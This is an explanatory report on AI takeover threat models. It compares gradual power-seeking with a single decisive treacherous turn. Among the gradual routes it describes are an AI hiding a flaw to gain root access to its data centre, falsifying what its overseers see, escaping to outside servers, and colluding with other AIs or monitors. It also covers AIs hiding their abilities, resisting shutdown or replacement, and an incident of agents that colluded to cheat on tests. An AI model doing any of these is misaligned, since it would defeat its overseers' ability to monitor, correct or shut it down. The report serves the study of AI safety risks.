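# Why a misaligned AI might gather resources and power step by step, by hacking and other general means, instead of through one catastrophic act

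## The question and the ideas it rests on

Researchers who warn that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe disagree about how. Some describe a single devastating act by an AI, while others describe an AI that gathers money, computing power and access to other people's systems step by step, perhaps by hacking and fraud, until nobody can stop it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* contains a well-known story in which an AI causes a catastrophe through one act. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, retold it in 2022. A team builds an AI that can improve its own abilities, tests it in isolation, finds nothing wrong and connects it to the internet. The economy grows and the team wins acclaim. Then one day everyone in the world dies. The AI had behaved well only so that people would deploy it and leave it running while it secretly made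 a biological or chemical weapon.

In the other story, an AI gains power gradually, not in a single day. It gets an account it wasn't meant to have, then some money, then the use of computers that its developers don't monitor. A bank or company could absorb any one of these losses and might blame ordinary crime. But the gains add up, and at some point the AI has enough computers, money and human helpers that attempts to switch it off fail. According to *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a February 2026 report from the Institute for Security and Technology, loss of control is more likely to emerge gradually than all at once. However, the report describes AI models gaining influence across society and the economy, which need not involve theft.

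Gradual accumulation means gaining power over many steps, none of which is a catastrophe by itself. A single decisive act is one action, or one short burst of actions, that ends human control or kills most people. Either could lead to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it.

The stories overlap more than they seem to, because a weapon takes materials, equipment and secrecy, which an AI would have to get somehow. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book, describes a stage of covert preparation before the open attack, when the AI makes its plan, pretends to be friendly and, if need be, escapes from human control. Both sides can therefore accept that an AI would take some preparatory steps, but they differ over whether those steps could themselves cause people to lose control,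 and over which part of the process most needs guarding.

### Misaligned AI, goals and power

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Similar problems are familiar in ordinary institutions. For example, a police force ordered to reduce the number of reported crimes can do so by discouraging people from reporting them. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a review of the arguments for catastrophic risk, gives an example from AI research. Developers wanted a system to win a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for scoring points. It learned to steer the boat in circles, collecting points endlessly, instead of winning the race.

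Writers define misalignment in different ways. Some apply the term to an AI's goals and others to its behaviour, as Thorstad (2026) notes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, but all of them mean goals or behaviour that people did not intend or do not want. The term also covers trivial cases. In Thorstad's example, an AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but no cause for fear. A forecast of catastrophe therefore has to assume a more serious fault than mere misalignment.

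Misalignment also differs from misuse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) call an AI aligned, as a first approximation, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. By that standard, an AI that steals because a criminal told it to is aligned with the criminal. The forecast in this report is about an AI that steals for its own purposes.

If we say an AI has purposes, we are treating it as an agent. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes artificial agents roughly as AI systems that have goals in the external world and beliefs about it, and that do whatever they believe will best achieve those goals. An AI can fit this description without consciousness or human feelings, and saying that it "wants" something means only that it has that goal and acts on its beliefs about how to achieve it.

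A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to achieve something else. If someone takes a job to pay for travel, travel is the final goal and money is an instrumental one. AI agents already form modest instrumental goals like this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes a 2026 incident in which one of Anthropic's Claude models sought an online account, and money towards getting it, only as steps in a test exercise.

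Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, through money, computing resources, access, allies or force. Savings are an everyday example. The same sum can pay for a holiday, a lawyer or three months without work, and the saver does not have to choose in advance.

### Why different goals call for the same means

The forecast rests on a thesis about instrumental goals. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies, which he called drives, unless their designers explicitly counteracted them.

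The standard illustration is a chess robot. When Omohundro presented the paper in a March 2008 talk, later posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he said that such a robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself and try to steal resources. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) sets out the reasoning. Suppose the robot's only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. It can't win games if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to prevent that. It needs computing power to choose its moves, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to get more of both. Nothing in its goal counts against theft or violence, so even this harmless-looking goal gives it a motive to break into computers and rob banks.

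The argument depends heavily on the step about theft and violence. A robot that also cared about the law, or about the people it robbed, would weigh the same gains differently. As a remedy, Omohundro proposes building AI systems with cooperative goals and surrounding them with laws and enforcement.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, and its most cited wording. Bostrom wrote that attaining any of several things would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom preferred to avoid the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. For example, most adults file a tax return, which keeps them out of trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to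 do it.

The two lists match closely:

| Omohundro | Bostrom | Why it would help with most goals |
|---|---|---|
| Self-protection | Self-preservation | An agent that no longer exists cannot work towards its goal |
| Protecting its goals from change | Goal-content integrity | A later version with other goals would work for those instead |
| Self-improvement | Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning and information lead to better decisions |
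| Efficient use of resources | Technological perfection | The same inputs yield more of what the agent wants |
| Acquiring resources | Resource acquisition | Most projects need matter, energy, money or computing power |

Bostrom paired this thesis with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A very intelligent AI could in principle care only about calculating the digits of pi. The orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible and doesn't predict which ones companies will build. But it implies that we can't assume an AI clever enough to take power would also be wise enough not to want it.

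Tarsney makes the idea of convergence more precise. Someone who knows nothing about an agent's final goals can treat them as a random ranking of possible outcomes, with no outcome favoured in advance. Suppose the agent must choose between two doors, where one leads only to outcome A and the other lets it pick either B or C. Leaving ties aside, each outcome has a one-in-three chance of being the agent's favourite, so the agent will take the second door with probability 2/3. More of the possible agents prefer the door with more options, and having more options is close to what people mean by power. This is only a tendency, since a third of the possible agents prefer the door to A. Tarsney finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but doubts how much it helps with prediction.

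Even an agent with a modest goal may keep acquiring resources. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. It could use further resources to count them again and again, becoming slightly more certain each time that there are 32. But it would continue only if it didn't have to give up anything that mattered to it. Bostrom writes that agents in general may often find it not worthwhile to acquire resources when doing so requires large sacrifices or when rivals of similar strength are competing for them. A present-day AI agent that would have to steal from well-defended companies is much closer to this situation than to that of a superintelligence without rivals, which Bostrom expects to acquire resources without limit.

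### Why resources and access matter, and why hacking can supply them

Resources are on both lists because an agent can convert them into many other things. Bales and colleagues give the example of an AI whose goal is to prove mathematical theorems. Even this AI could use money, either to hire research assistants or to pay for computers that search through possible proofs. Computing power is also what an AI runs on. With more of it, an AI can run faster or in more copies, and having copies in different places makes it harder to destroy.

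Neither list includes access, meaning the ability to read from, or act through, a computer system, an account or an organisation. But several of the listed goals depend on it. An AI usually runs on machines that belong to someone else, and whoever administers those machines can alter the AI or turn it off. Access to the right system therefore affects whether an AI survives and keeps its goals, as well as what it can buy or find out.

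This is why hacking, or gaining unauthorised access to computer systems, is prominent in forecasts of this kind. One intrusion can yield money, confidential information or computing power, and if it reaches the systems people use to supervise the AI, it can protect the AI from shutdown. *Superintelligence 8* lists hacking among six abilities that Bostrom thought especially important to an AI seeking control of the world. In his account, the AI could use it to steal hardware, money and infrastructure, and to escape human control.

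Human hackers have already shown much of this range. 80,000 Hours cites the theft of $624 million from Ronin Network, a cryptocurrency service, which nobody noticed for six days; the Stuxnet virus, which destroyed centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme; and a Russian attack in 2016 that caused blackouts in Ukraine. All three took skilled people, and none gave the attackers anything like control of a country. They show that hacking can bring in large sums and cause physical damage, which is not enough to support the forecast.

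Hacking would also be useful to an AI that had not settled on a plan, because the money and computers it could gain are useful to nearly any agent. A biological weapon, by contrast, is useful only to an agent that means to kill or threaten.

The general usefulness of resources is not a reason to prefer crime, though, because money from honest work buys the same things as stolen money. Zero-sum acquisition means taking control of something that already exists from someone else, without creating anything of value, and theft is the clearest case. Lawful acquisition means gaining resources within the law, by work, trade, investment or gift. Omohundro names trade alongside manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways for an AI to get what others have. He also argues that resources are worth more the sooner an agent has them, because it can use them for longer and keep others from getting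 them first. That favours taking, but a thief risks discovery, which for an AI could mean shutdown or retraining. Instrumental convergence does not settle which consideration weighs more, because that depends on the AI's abilities and on how closely people are watching.

### Three questions and four views

Arguments about power-seeking AI often conflate three questions: whether an AI would seek power, how it would do so, and whether that method would lead to catastrophe.

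Thorstad sets out an influential argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in six steps: (1) by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use; (4) some of the misaligned agents will seek power over humans in high-impact ways; (5) this will grow into the complete disempowerment of humanity; and (6) that will be an existential catastrophe. The fourth step concerns what an AI would want and the last two concern the outcome, but no step specifies whether the AI would steal, trade, persuade or kill to get there.

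Instrumental convergence is mainly about whether an AI would want power, rather than how it would get it, and philosophers dispute the thesis even on the first question. Thorstad denies that the usefulness of power shows that an AI would pursue it. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* tests the thesis with decision theory and finds only limited biases in its favour. Bostrom explicitly declines to predict how an AI would gain power. In his account, we can foresee that an agent will pursue the convergent goals, but not which specific actions it will take. The claim that an AI would hack its way to power step by step therefore needs its own support, from what AI systems can do, what they have done, and what disadvantages each route would have for them.

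Whether the route leads to catastrophe is a separate question. Tarsney mentions several ways it might: people's loss of power could itself be a catastrophe, the AI could use its power for final goals that are terrible for humanity, or the best means of getting and keeping power could include killing or enslaving people. But an AI could want power, steal a lot of money and then lose everything when investigators found it. Conversely, Bales and colleagues note that humans might voluntarily give up significant power to AI systems because they are useful, as when a military lets AI control its drones. That could end badly even if no AI had broken into anything. A break-in by an AI agent is therefore fairly direct evidence about routes, weaker evidence about what the agent wanted, and very little evidence about whether such acts could add up to a loss of control.

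Four views give different answers to these questions:

- A misaligned AI would take control step by step, mostly through fairly easy acts of zero-sum acquisition such as breaking into the computers it runs on, and people could lose control long before any open attack.
- Thefts of that kind may well happen, but the main danger is a single decisive act by an AI far more capable than any human, and preventing the thefts would leave that danger in place.
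- AI systems would gain most of their power lawfully, because people and companies hand it to them for the sake of their usefulness or because the systems earn it through work and trade.
- Power would be useful to an AI, but that gives little reason to expect the AI to seek it, least of all on the scale needed to disempower humanity.

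## The view that an AI would take control step by step

The clearest case for expecting an AI to seize control gradually is in a short 2022 post by Buck Shlegeris, *The prototypical catastrophic AI action is getting root access to its datacenter*. Shlegeris leads Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. Root access is full administrative control of a computer, including the ability to change what other people see and do on it.

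### A small act inside the data centre

The AI in Shlegeris's story is powerful and useful but can't yet manage without people. Its work includes writing code for the data centre where it runs, and it hides a flaw in that code that gives it root access to every computer there. It can then intercept the staff's commands and alter what they see. For another month, researchers go on improving their AI systems without knowing that some of their information is false. By then the AI is strong enough to act openly, defending its data centres and building factories. Shlegeris writes that people would probably die at this point, if they die at all.

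The post contrasts this with a story in which an AI invents molecular machines and pays a stranger on the internet to mix the ingredients. That AI would have to solve scientific problems that no human has solved. The AI in the data centre has a fairly easy task, of a kind that human hackers already manage. It also has an advantage over the people who check its code, because it succeeds if they miss a single flaw.

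Taking over a data centre is also zero-sum, so the AI can do it without first becoming a better engineer or entrepreneur than the people around it. Shlegeris therefore expects such acts to come before world-changing inventions.

A stolen data centre is more useful to an AI than most stolen property because of the software that runs there. Carl Shulman, whom Shlegeris credits with part of the example, made this point in a 2023 podcast interview, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (Patel, 2023). Developers use software to train an AI, inspect it and limit what it can do on the internet, and an AI that controls the computers can change that software. It could remove the limits and send its developers reassuring reports. Shulman reasons that any AI seen seizing territory or shooting people must have got past these controls some time before, so people could lose "relatively early" without noticing.

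After that, the AI gains power through many separate actions, and people supply most of that power. Giant data centres are few and easy to locate, so an AI that had secretly taken one over would have good reason to keep the takeover secret. Companies would keep buying chips for it, and governments afraid of their rivals might build automated armies with its help. One scenario Shulman describes ends with such an army disobeying an order. Stolen money plays only a small part. Shulman mentions North Korea's thefts of cryptocurrency to show how an AI might pay human helpers, but adds that tens of billions of dollars would not be enough to build a nation-scale military.

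Nearly everything in this account depends on the early step in which the AI stops the staff from monitoring it. Shlegeris calls this step catastrophic in a technical sense, meaning that it is unacceptable even if it happens very rarely and the AI behaves well the rest of the time. Nobody is hurt on the day it happens. If the staff discovered the intrusion within a week, they could probably still disconnect the machines, and the intrusion would be recorded as a serious security incident.

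### Why careful overseers might miss it

In thinking about AI safety, Shlegeris often separates low-stakes work, where no single mistake matters much, from high-stakes work, where one action could be unacceptable. For high-stakes work, Shlegeris imagines that people have a slow and expensive but reliable way to tell whether a proposed action would be catastrophic.

Some people find this puzzling. If an AI could take over the world in one action, and people could reliably check any action, why not ask it for a few enormously valuable actions, such as solving the alignment problem, and check each one very carefully?

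Shlegeris answers that the AI in question isn't powerful enough to transform the world in a few actions, whether to help or to harm. But it works in such a precarious situation that a few small changes could make people lose much of their control, and those changes could be hard to distinguish from its ordinary work.

Many small actions are harder to check than a few large ones. Suppose a thorough check of one action takes an expert a working day. Ten world-changing actions would take ten days to check, but 100,000 small changes to a company's code would take one expert about 400 years. If the company instead checked a random 1% of the changes, a single harmful change would have a 99% chance of going unchecked.

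An AI that has to misbehave often is much more likely to be caught. If it needed 300 harmful changes and each had a 1% chance of discovery, it would get through all of them undetected only about 5% of the time. An AI that steals from banks while its developers' monitoring is intact risks discovery with every theft. It could avoid this repeated risk by taking control of the monitoring first.

The reasoning holds only if people have a way to check AI work that they can trust. In a discussion below the post, Shlegeris said the claim covers the risks that remain once people have learned to judge AI work too complex for them to evaluate unaided. Without that ability, a few large actions would not be safe either, since people might approve an invention they did not understand. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum on AI safety, replied that protecting the data centre is necessary but that the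 harder problem comes later, with AIs far more intelligent than humans.

### Escape, and resources that need no break-in

Shlegeris later wished that the post had given escape from the data centre as much weight as taking it over, and about a year after writing it thought the two were about equally likely. Developers can no longer simply switch off an AI that has escaped, but it has to find other computers and pay for them or keep stealing them. If the AI stays, it has excellent hardware and a staff to maintain it, but only until someone notices.

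In a 2025 interview, *the 4 most likely ways for AI to take over*, Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, calls the hidden version inside a company a "rogue deployment". Greenblatt thinks it becomes plausible once AIs do nearly all of an AI company's work, because the staff might no longer even know which programs had run. The AIs could then tamper with their successors' training to make the successors serve them. Greenblatt thinks people could plausibly control misaligned AIs of roughly human ability, particularly if they slowed down somewhat, but is sceptical that they could control much more capable ones.

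Habryka questioned whether the AI would need its own data centre. It could break into another server, persuade a stranger to buy computing power for it, convince a researcher that it deserved a larger share of the existing machines, threaten someone, or trade. Shlegeris accepted nearly all of this and restated the claim more broadly. In his version, the dangerous act takes a resource from someone else in a way that stops people from seeing or interfering, and it need not be decisive in itself.

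Shlegeris argued that an AI's purchases can be zero-sum even though they are trades. If an AI spends its developers' money on computers that they don't know about, it has taken that money from them. The purchase would be much less zero-sum if the AI made a hugely valuable invention, sold it and bought the computers with the proceeds. Shlegeris expects secret spending to come first.

Including means other than hacking makes the claim more plausible but also less distinctive. A stranger who willingly rents a server to an AI has lost nothing, and a researcher who gives it more computing power has made a decision they were entitled to make. In the wider version, the resources still end up where people can't see or withdraw them. An AI that used these means would also be harder to catch, because security staff who look for break-ins would not find one.

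80,000 Hours lists seven ways an AI could gain power: hacking, getting money, influencing individuals, influencing society, developing new technology, improving itself and gaining the capacity to destroy. Any of these could help with the others. For example, an AI could use stolen money to pay for computers or human helpers.

### How many AIs, and how capable?

In Shlegeris's story, one AI in one data centre is enough. Other writers reach similar fears from different assumptions. In *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives* (2023), the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt imagines an AI that spreads to stolen computers. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs no more intelligent than people could defeat humanity through numbers and resources. In a talk called *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the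 alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes AI systems acting together against people in a world that already depends on them.

| | Ability of the AIs | Number of AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Shlegeris | Very useful in AI research, but not yet able to do without people | One is enough for the first act |
| Steinhardt | Superhuman at programming, hacking and persuasion; human-level at planning; five times human speed | Thousands of copies |
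| Karnofsky | Equal to a human at almost anything a remote worker can do | Several hundred million copies, and later perhaps billions |
| Christiano | Expert enough to run much of the economy and to monitor other AIs | Very many systems of different kinds, with no figure given |

### From a drive for information to a drive for resources

Steinhardt's first scenario begins with harmless training in which developers teach an AI to look up information that will help it with a task. The AI develops what Steinhardt calls a drive, a consistent pattern of behaviour that pushes towards a particular outcome. A curious user then asks it to collect everything it can find about physics and leaves it running for several weeks. Because language models tend to continue the pattern of their own earlier output, each search makes further searching more likely, until the drive is stronger than the AI's safety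 training.

The AI could gather information faster with more computing power, so it hacks into other people's computers and runs copies of itself on them. It also hacks surveillance cameras and messaging servers. Eventually it realises that people will try to shut it down, so it disrupts power grids, communications and defence systems to prevent that. Nobody gave it the goal of gaining power, and it acquires that goal only because power helps it collect information. Steinhardt thinks humanity might well win the resulting struggle, but he would not count on it.

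In this scenario, running one copy of the AI at human speed would take an estimated 400 trillion calculations a second. Stolen machines that together managed a million trillion a second, roughly 0.01% of the world's computing power in 2023, could run 2,500 copies. In one week, those copies would do about 48 years of work between them.

Steinhardt estimates that the AI could run millions of copies of itself if it took over its own data centre. The scenario does not use this route because large data centres have many safeguards and the AI would struggle to escape detection. This conflicts with Shlegeris's claim that the first act is fairly easy, but the two AIs start from different positions. Shlegeris's AI writes the data centre's own software, while Steinhardt's is a product that an ordinary user has left running. How easy the first act is may depend more on the access that developers have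 already given the AI than on its skill.

Steinhardt also consulted specialists. Two or three systems engineers thought that spreading a large AI across ordinary people's computers would make it about 1,000 times less efficient, and one also expected it to think slowly. They thought smaller commercial data centres were a more plausible target. A security researcher was very unsure how many machines an AI could infect. Looking into such details moderately lowered Steinhardt's overall estimate of the risk.

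Steinhardt describes three other scenarios and considers two of them more plausible than the story about information. In one, a company's AI, built for ruthless competition, gains its position mostly through business by selling hundreds of millions of cheap household robots, then suddenly uses them as weapons. In the other, a government uses an AI for a cyberattack, and some copies lose the restriction that kept them to the chosen target. Those copies spread further than the rest and soon outnumber them. They don't need to reason about distant goals to gather resources, because the copies that seize the most computers become the most common. In the remaining scenario, which Steinhardt ranks last, terrorists use an AI to make a virus.

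For each scenario, Steinhardt gives a 3% to 20% probability that something like it is possible, which is a weaker claim than saying it will happen. One reader objected that an AI with a hundred million users would go through thousands of runs like the physics search at the same time. If so, people would probably see many smaller failures before any run got as far as the one in Steinhardt's scenario.

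### Winning by numbers

Karnofsky assumes that AIs would want to overthrow humanity and would be willing to work together, and asks whether they could succeed without being more intelligent than people.

Karnofsky's central calculation compares the computing power needed to train an AI with the computing power needed to run it. Drawing on a forecasting report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he supposes that the first human-level AI takes 10^30 calculations to train and 10^14 calculations a second to run. The developer could then use the computing power that trained the AI to run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, or to run some 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and about 6% of the world's working-age population. If the copies earned money, they could pay for more computers, and their numbers might reach billions.

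All these copies would at first run on computers that people own and can turn off. To avoid being shut down, Karnofsky writes, the AIs would need a "headquarters", a place where they could run servers and build equipment without interference. Human allies might rent one for them, in return for money or under threat. Or the AIs might use a company's servers while appearing to work for the company, which is close to what happens in Shlegeris's story. To gain power, the AIs would need to direct their own work without supervision, however many copies there were, so Karnofsky's argument still depends on an early failure of oversight.

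A step-by-step takeover would also depend on people to accumulate much of the AIs' resources and power. In Karnofsky's main scenario, companies create the huge population of AIs because it is profitable, and the AIs mostly behave well while they wait. AIs occasionally cause trouble, but not enough to make the world stop using them.

A second scenario comes closer to an AI seizing resources step by step. People create few human-level AIs and leave most of the world's computing power free for other uses. One AI breaks into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruits some human helpers and starts to earn money. Its helpers rent more servers, and from outside the operation could look like a small investment firm. In Karnofsky's view, slowing the deployment of AI would not remove the danger, because a single escaped AI would find plenty of computers to expand into and few rivals for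 them.

### When AIs guard other AIs

In the scenario Christiano describes in his talk, AI systems already run factories and investment firms, write most code and would do most of the fighting in a war before anything goes badly wrong. People no longer understand much of what these systems do, so people judge the systems by results and rely on other AIs to catch bad behaviour. A single misaligned AI would achieve little, since the others would stop it or alert people. Christiano worries that all the most advanced AIs might have the same fault.

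An AI in that position would have a reason to rebel only if it expected the others to join in. Christiano compares this to a revolt or a coup, where people may stay obedient for years because each expects the rest to. A war, some other shock, or a few early defections could change those expectations.

Two groups of AIs with almost the same inclination to rebel could behave very differently. Suppose one of five AIs would rebel unprompted, and the other four would rebel after seeing one, two, three and four others do so, respectively. The first would prompt the second, and so on until all five had rebelled. But if the second AI needed to see two others rebel instead of one, only the first would rebel. A long period of good behaviour would therefore be weak evidence of safety.

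Christiano is unsure that small offences would come first. Suppose an AI damages a server and its developers give it a low score for that in training. Christiano does not know whether the AI would be more likely to learn to behave well or to misbehave only when nobody could give it a low score afterwards. An AI that learned the second lesson would avoid small thefts and wait for a chance to do something much bigger. Christiano expects AIs to reach a position of power gradually, but this is a reason to think they could then seize control suddenly.

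In the talk, Christiano considers his more speculative conclusions "tens of percent" likely rather than very likely. He also thinks that if the problems are real, experiments will probably give clear evidence of them in advance.

Christiano's and Karnofsky's scenarios both require AIs to cooperate against people. Karnofsky suggests they could do so by means as simple as email, but critics have pointed out that an overseer could pose as an AI and ask about the plan. More generally, methods that let AIs verify one another's intentions might also let people verify those intentions. A reader of the 80,000 Hours article objected that if AIs gain power slowly, other AIs with other goals have time to appear, and each might see the others as its greatest threat.

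Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, accepts part of the gradual view. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), he considers a scenario in which each generation of AI helps to build a less trustworthy successor much more realistic than one that depends on a sudden leap in ability. But he argues that current AIs show only "bounded misalignment", meaning that they cut corners on a task or pursue it too eagerly, and by and large do not pretend to work on it while secretly pursuing something unrelated. If so, an AI that does a job and an AI that monitors it would share no hidden aim.

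The value of using several monitors depends on whether they would side with the AI they watch. If three monitors each miss 10% of harmful acts and their mistakes are independent, only one act in a thousand will get past all three. But adding more monitors achieves nothing if they side with the AI.

In August 2026, a month after Barak published the essay, investigators reported that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had found a way to communicate and had cooperated to cheat on a set of tests. They were still trying to pass the tests, which fits Barak's description of failures that stay close to the task. But they had formed large teams without anyone's permission, so separating AIs from one another may be a weaker safeguard than it seems. The agents all had similar tasks, so the incident doesn't show whether an AI assigned to monitor them would have joined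 in.

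## The view that the decisive single act is the main danger

Some researchers expect misaligned AIs to steal and deceive but still regard theft as a secondary problem. They mainly fear an AI that gives no sign of its intentions until it can kill everyone, or take permanent control, in a move nobody could resist.

### The treacherous turn

In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from *Superintelligence*, an AI cooperates while it is weak, and cooperates more as it becomes more intelligent. Once it is strong enough, it strikes "without warning or provocation" and starts reshaping the world to suit its own goals. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a 2025 survey, compares this to King Lear, who divides his kingdom among daughters whose devotion lasts only while it is useful to them. While people can still retrain an AI or switch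 it off, it has a similar reason to hide any goals they would reject.

Bostrom's story is largely about how experience could mislead people. In it, driverless trucks crash and military drones fire on civilians, and engineers fix the faults by making the systems more intelligent. People conclude that more intelligent AI is safer, and years of accident statistics support this. The pattern then fails for an AI intelligent enough to see why it should behave well for now. Testing doesn't show whether an AI is safe, because one that shares its developers' goals and one that is waiting to act against them would both pass.

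The AI need not have planned its betrayal from the start. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful and pleasant, but later it realizes that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully. Until then, it has no hidden plan for anyone to discover. *Treacherous Turn*, a short explanation on the AI Alignment Forum, adds that a weak agent may cooperate because trade is its best way to get what it wants, then stop once it can use force.

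Two mathematical models from November 2026 suggest that a population of AIs could produce something similar without deliberate deception. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), overseers penalise disobedient AIs but sometimes penalise an obedient one by mistake. AIs that only appear obedient, or that escape, avoid the penalties, so very harsh penalties give them an advantage over obedient AIs. In one worked case, genuine obedience spreads only if the penalty is between about 0.12 and 0.56 on the model's scale. Lower penalties favour open disobedience, and higher ones favour escaping or only appearing obedient.

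The other model, in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), has a tipping point. Suppose an aligned AI leaves people 10% of its resources, which a misaligned one would keep. Monitors catch a misaligned AI half the time and then remove 30% of its resources. Its average loss is 15%, more than the 10% an aligned AI gives up, so misaligned AIs die out. But if the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population, detection becomes less likely as misalignment spreads. Once a third of the AIs are misaligned, their average loss has fallen to 10%, the same as for aligned AIs. Beyond that point, misaligned AIs take over. Both models describe how a sudden change could happen, but not how likely it is.

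There is little experimental evidence. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on hidden flaws in AI, describes an attempt to train agents to make a treacherous turn in simple simulated environments that rewarded it. No agent learned to do so through ordinary training, although the researchers could easily plant the behaviour by tampering with the training data. These agents were far simpler than the AI Bostrom has in mind, so the result is weak evidence of how an AI that can reason about its overseers would behave.

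### An advantage large enough to win

A treacherous turn works only if the AI can overcome everyone who resists it. Bostrom calls this a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), an earlier post from the online reading group, defines it as a lead in technology and other resources "sufficient for complete world domination". An AI with such a lead could form what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-maker powerful enough to solve every major problem of global coordination.

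Whether anyone could gain such a lead depends heavily on how fast AI improves. In the historical cases that Bostrom considers, leading projects were between a few months and a few years ahead of the next. Suppose an AI project is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If going from human-level ability to something far greater takes ten years, the rival is never far behind. But if it takes one month, the leader finishes five months before the rival begins.

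Christiano disagreed in the same post, arguing that new technologies usually spread because their owners gain more by selling them than by hoarding them. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano considered such a jump conceivable but unlikely.

A reader objected that an AI would not need to produce all this wealth if it could steal faster than the world economy grew. Christiano replied that the AI would then have to be better at theft than everyone else. He thought others were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force than to let it rob the world without serious consequences. But he agreed with Bostrom that a very fast and unexpected jump in ability could produce a decisive advantage, so much of the case for a single decisive act depends on such a jump.

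Another participant cited the conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires by a few hundred Spaniards as a precedent. Others pointed out that the Spaniards owed much of their success to disease and large numbers of local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, answered that an AI could have allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI somehow in charge at the end. His answer makes the precedent more relevant, but it also makes the takeover look less like a single act, since winning allies takes time.

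### Why an AI might avoid early theft

An AI planning to seize power in one act would have good reason to avoid small thefts beforehand, just as someone planning to empty a bank's vault has good reason not to steal from the tills the week before. If its developers caught it stealing, they could retrain it, restrict it and look for the same fault in their other models. A small theft would gain it little and could ruin its chance of taking everything else. It would have the same reason to hide its abilities. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* includes a proof that if people would halt a highly capable AI on learning how capable it was, the AI would do better by seeming less capable.

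The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy takes this furthest in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*. An AI doesn't age, so it could spend decades building trust and making people depend on it for energy, finance and security before it did anything openly hostile. It would gain a great deal of power, but by being patient and useful, and it would commit as few crimes as possible.

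Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, present the best-known version of the view that one AI could end humanity in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the book's website, they argue that a superintelligence would not make clumsy mistakes that gave people a chance to stop it, so any disaster that served as a warning would almost certainly come from a much weaker AI. They also think the danger would not grow in proportion to ability, since an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet. On this view, a long record of manageable incidents is no reason to expect the next one to be manageable.

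The argument that theft warns the victims applies only to theft that they notice and trace to an AI. It does not apply to Shlegeris's AI, which takes control of the monitoring first. The argument also assumes that people would react, but Yudkowsky and Soares themselves describe the response to AIs that lied or tried to escape in tests as "a collective shrug". *Warning shots for AI existential risk* also concludes that there may never be a warning that brings an adequate response. If so, an AI would lose less by stealing openly than the argument implies. But a developer could retrain a thieving AI without waiting for governments or the public to act, and retraining might be the greater threat to the AI.

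Waiting for the right moment also takes skills that current AIs lack. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control, and that they would first have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. A clumsy theft by a current AI is therefore weak evidence about whether a far more capable one would steal early.

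### The costs of waiting

An AI that waits may lose its chance. Developers modify their models and retire them when newer ones arrive, so Yampolskiy's AI can prepare for decades only if something like it survives that long with the same goals. Investigators might also discover its intentions while it waits.

Bostrom anticipates part of this problem. An AI might accept its own shutdown if it expected its developers to give the next model similar goals. It might even malfunction in a way that made the engineers think they had learned something reassuring, so that they would trust the next model more. An AI would then lose less by waiting, but only if it had good reason to expect a successor with similar goals.

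*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how fear could give both people and an AI a reason to strike first, even if both would rather cooperate. In this scenario, people worry that the AI will gain the upper hand, while the AI expects that they may shut it down.

An AI that acts early need not try to take over the world. Kaj Sotala (2018) points out in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* that it might only want more freedom to act, or protection from stronger AIs that could attempt a takeover of their own. Such an AI could turn against its developers at a much lower level of ability than a takeover would require. Suppose it expects a newer model to replace it next month and thinks it has almost no chance of defeating humanity. Copying itself to an outside computer might still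 seem worth the risk.

### Habryka's objection

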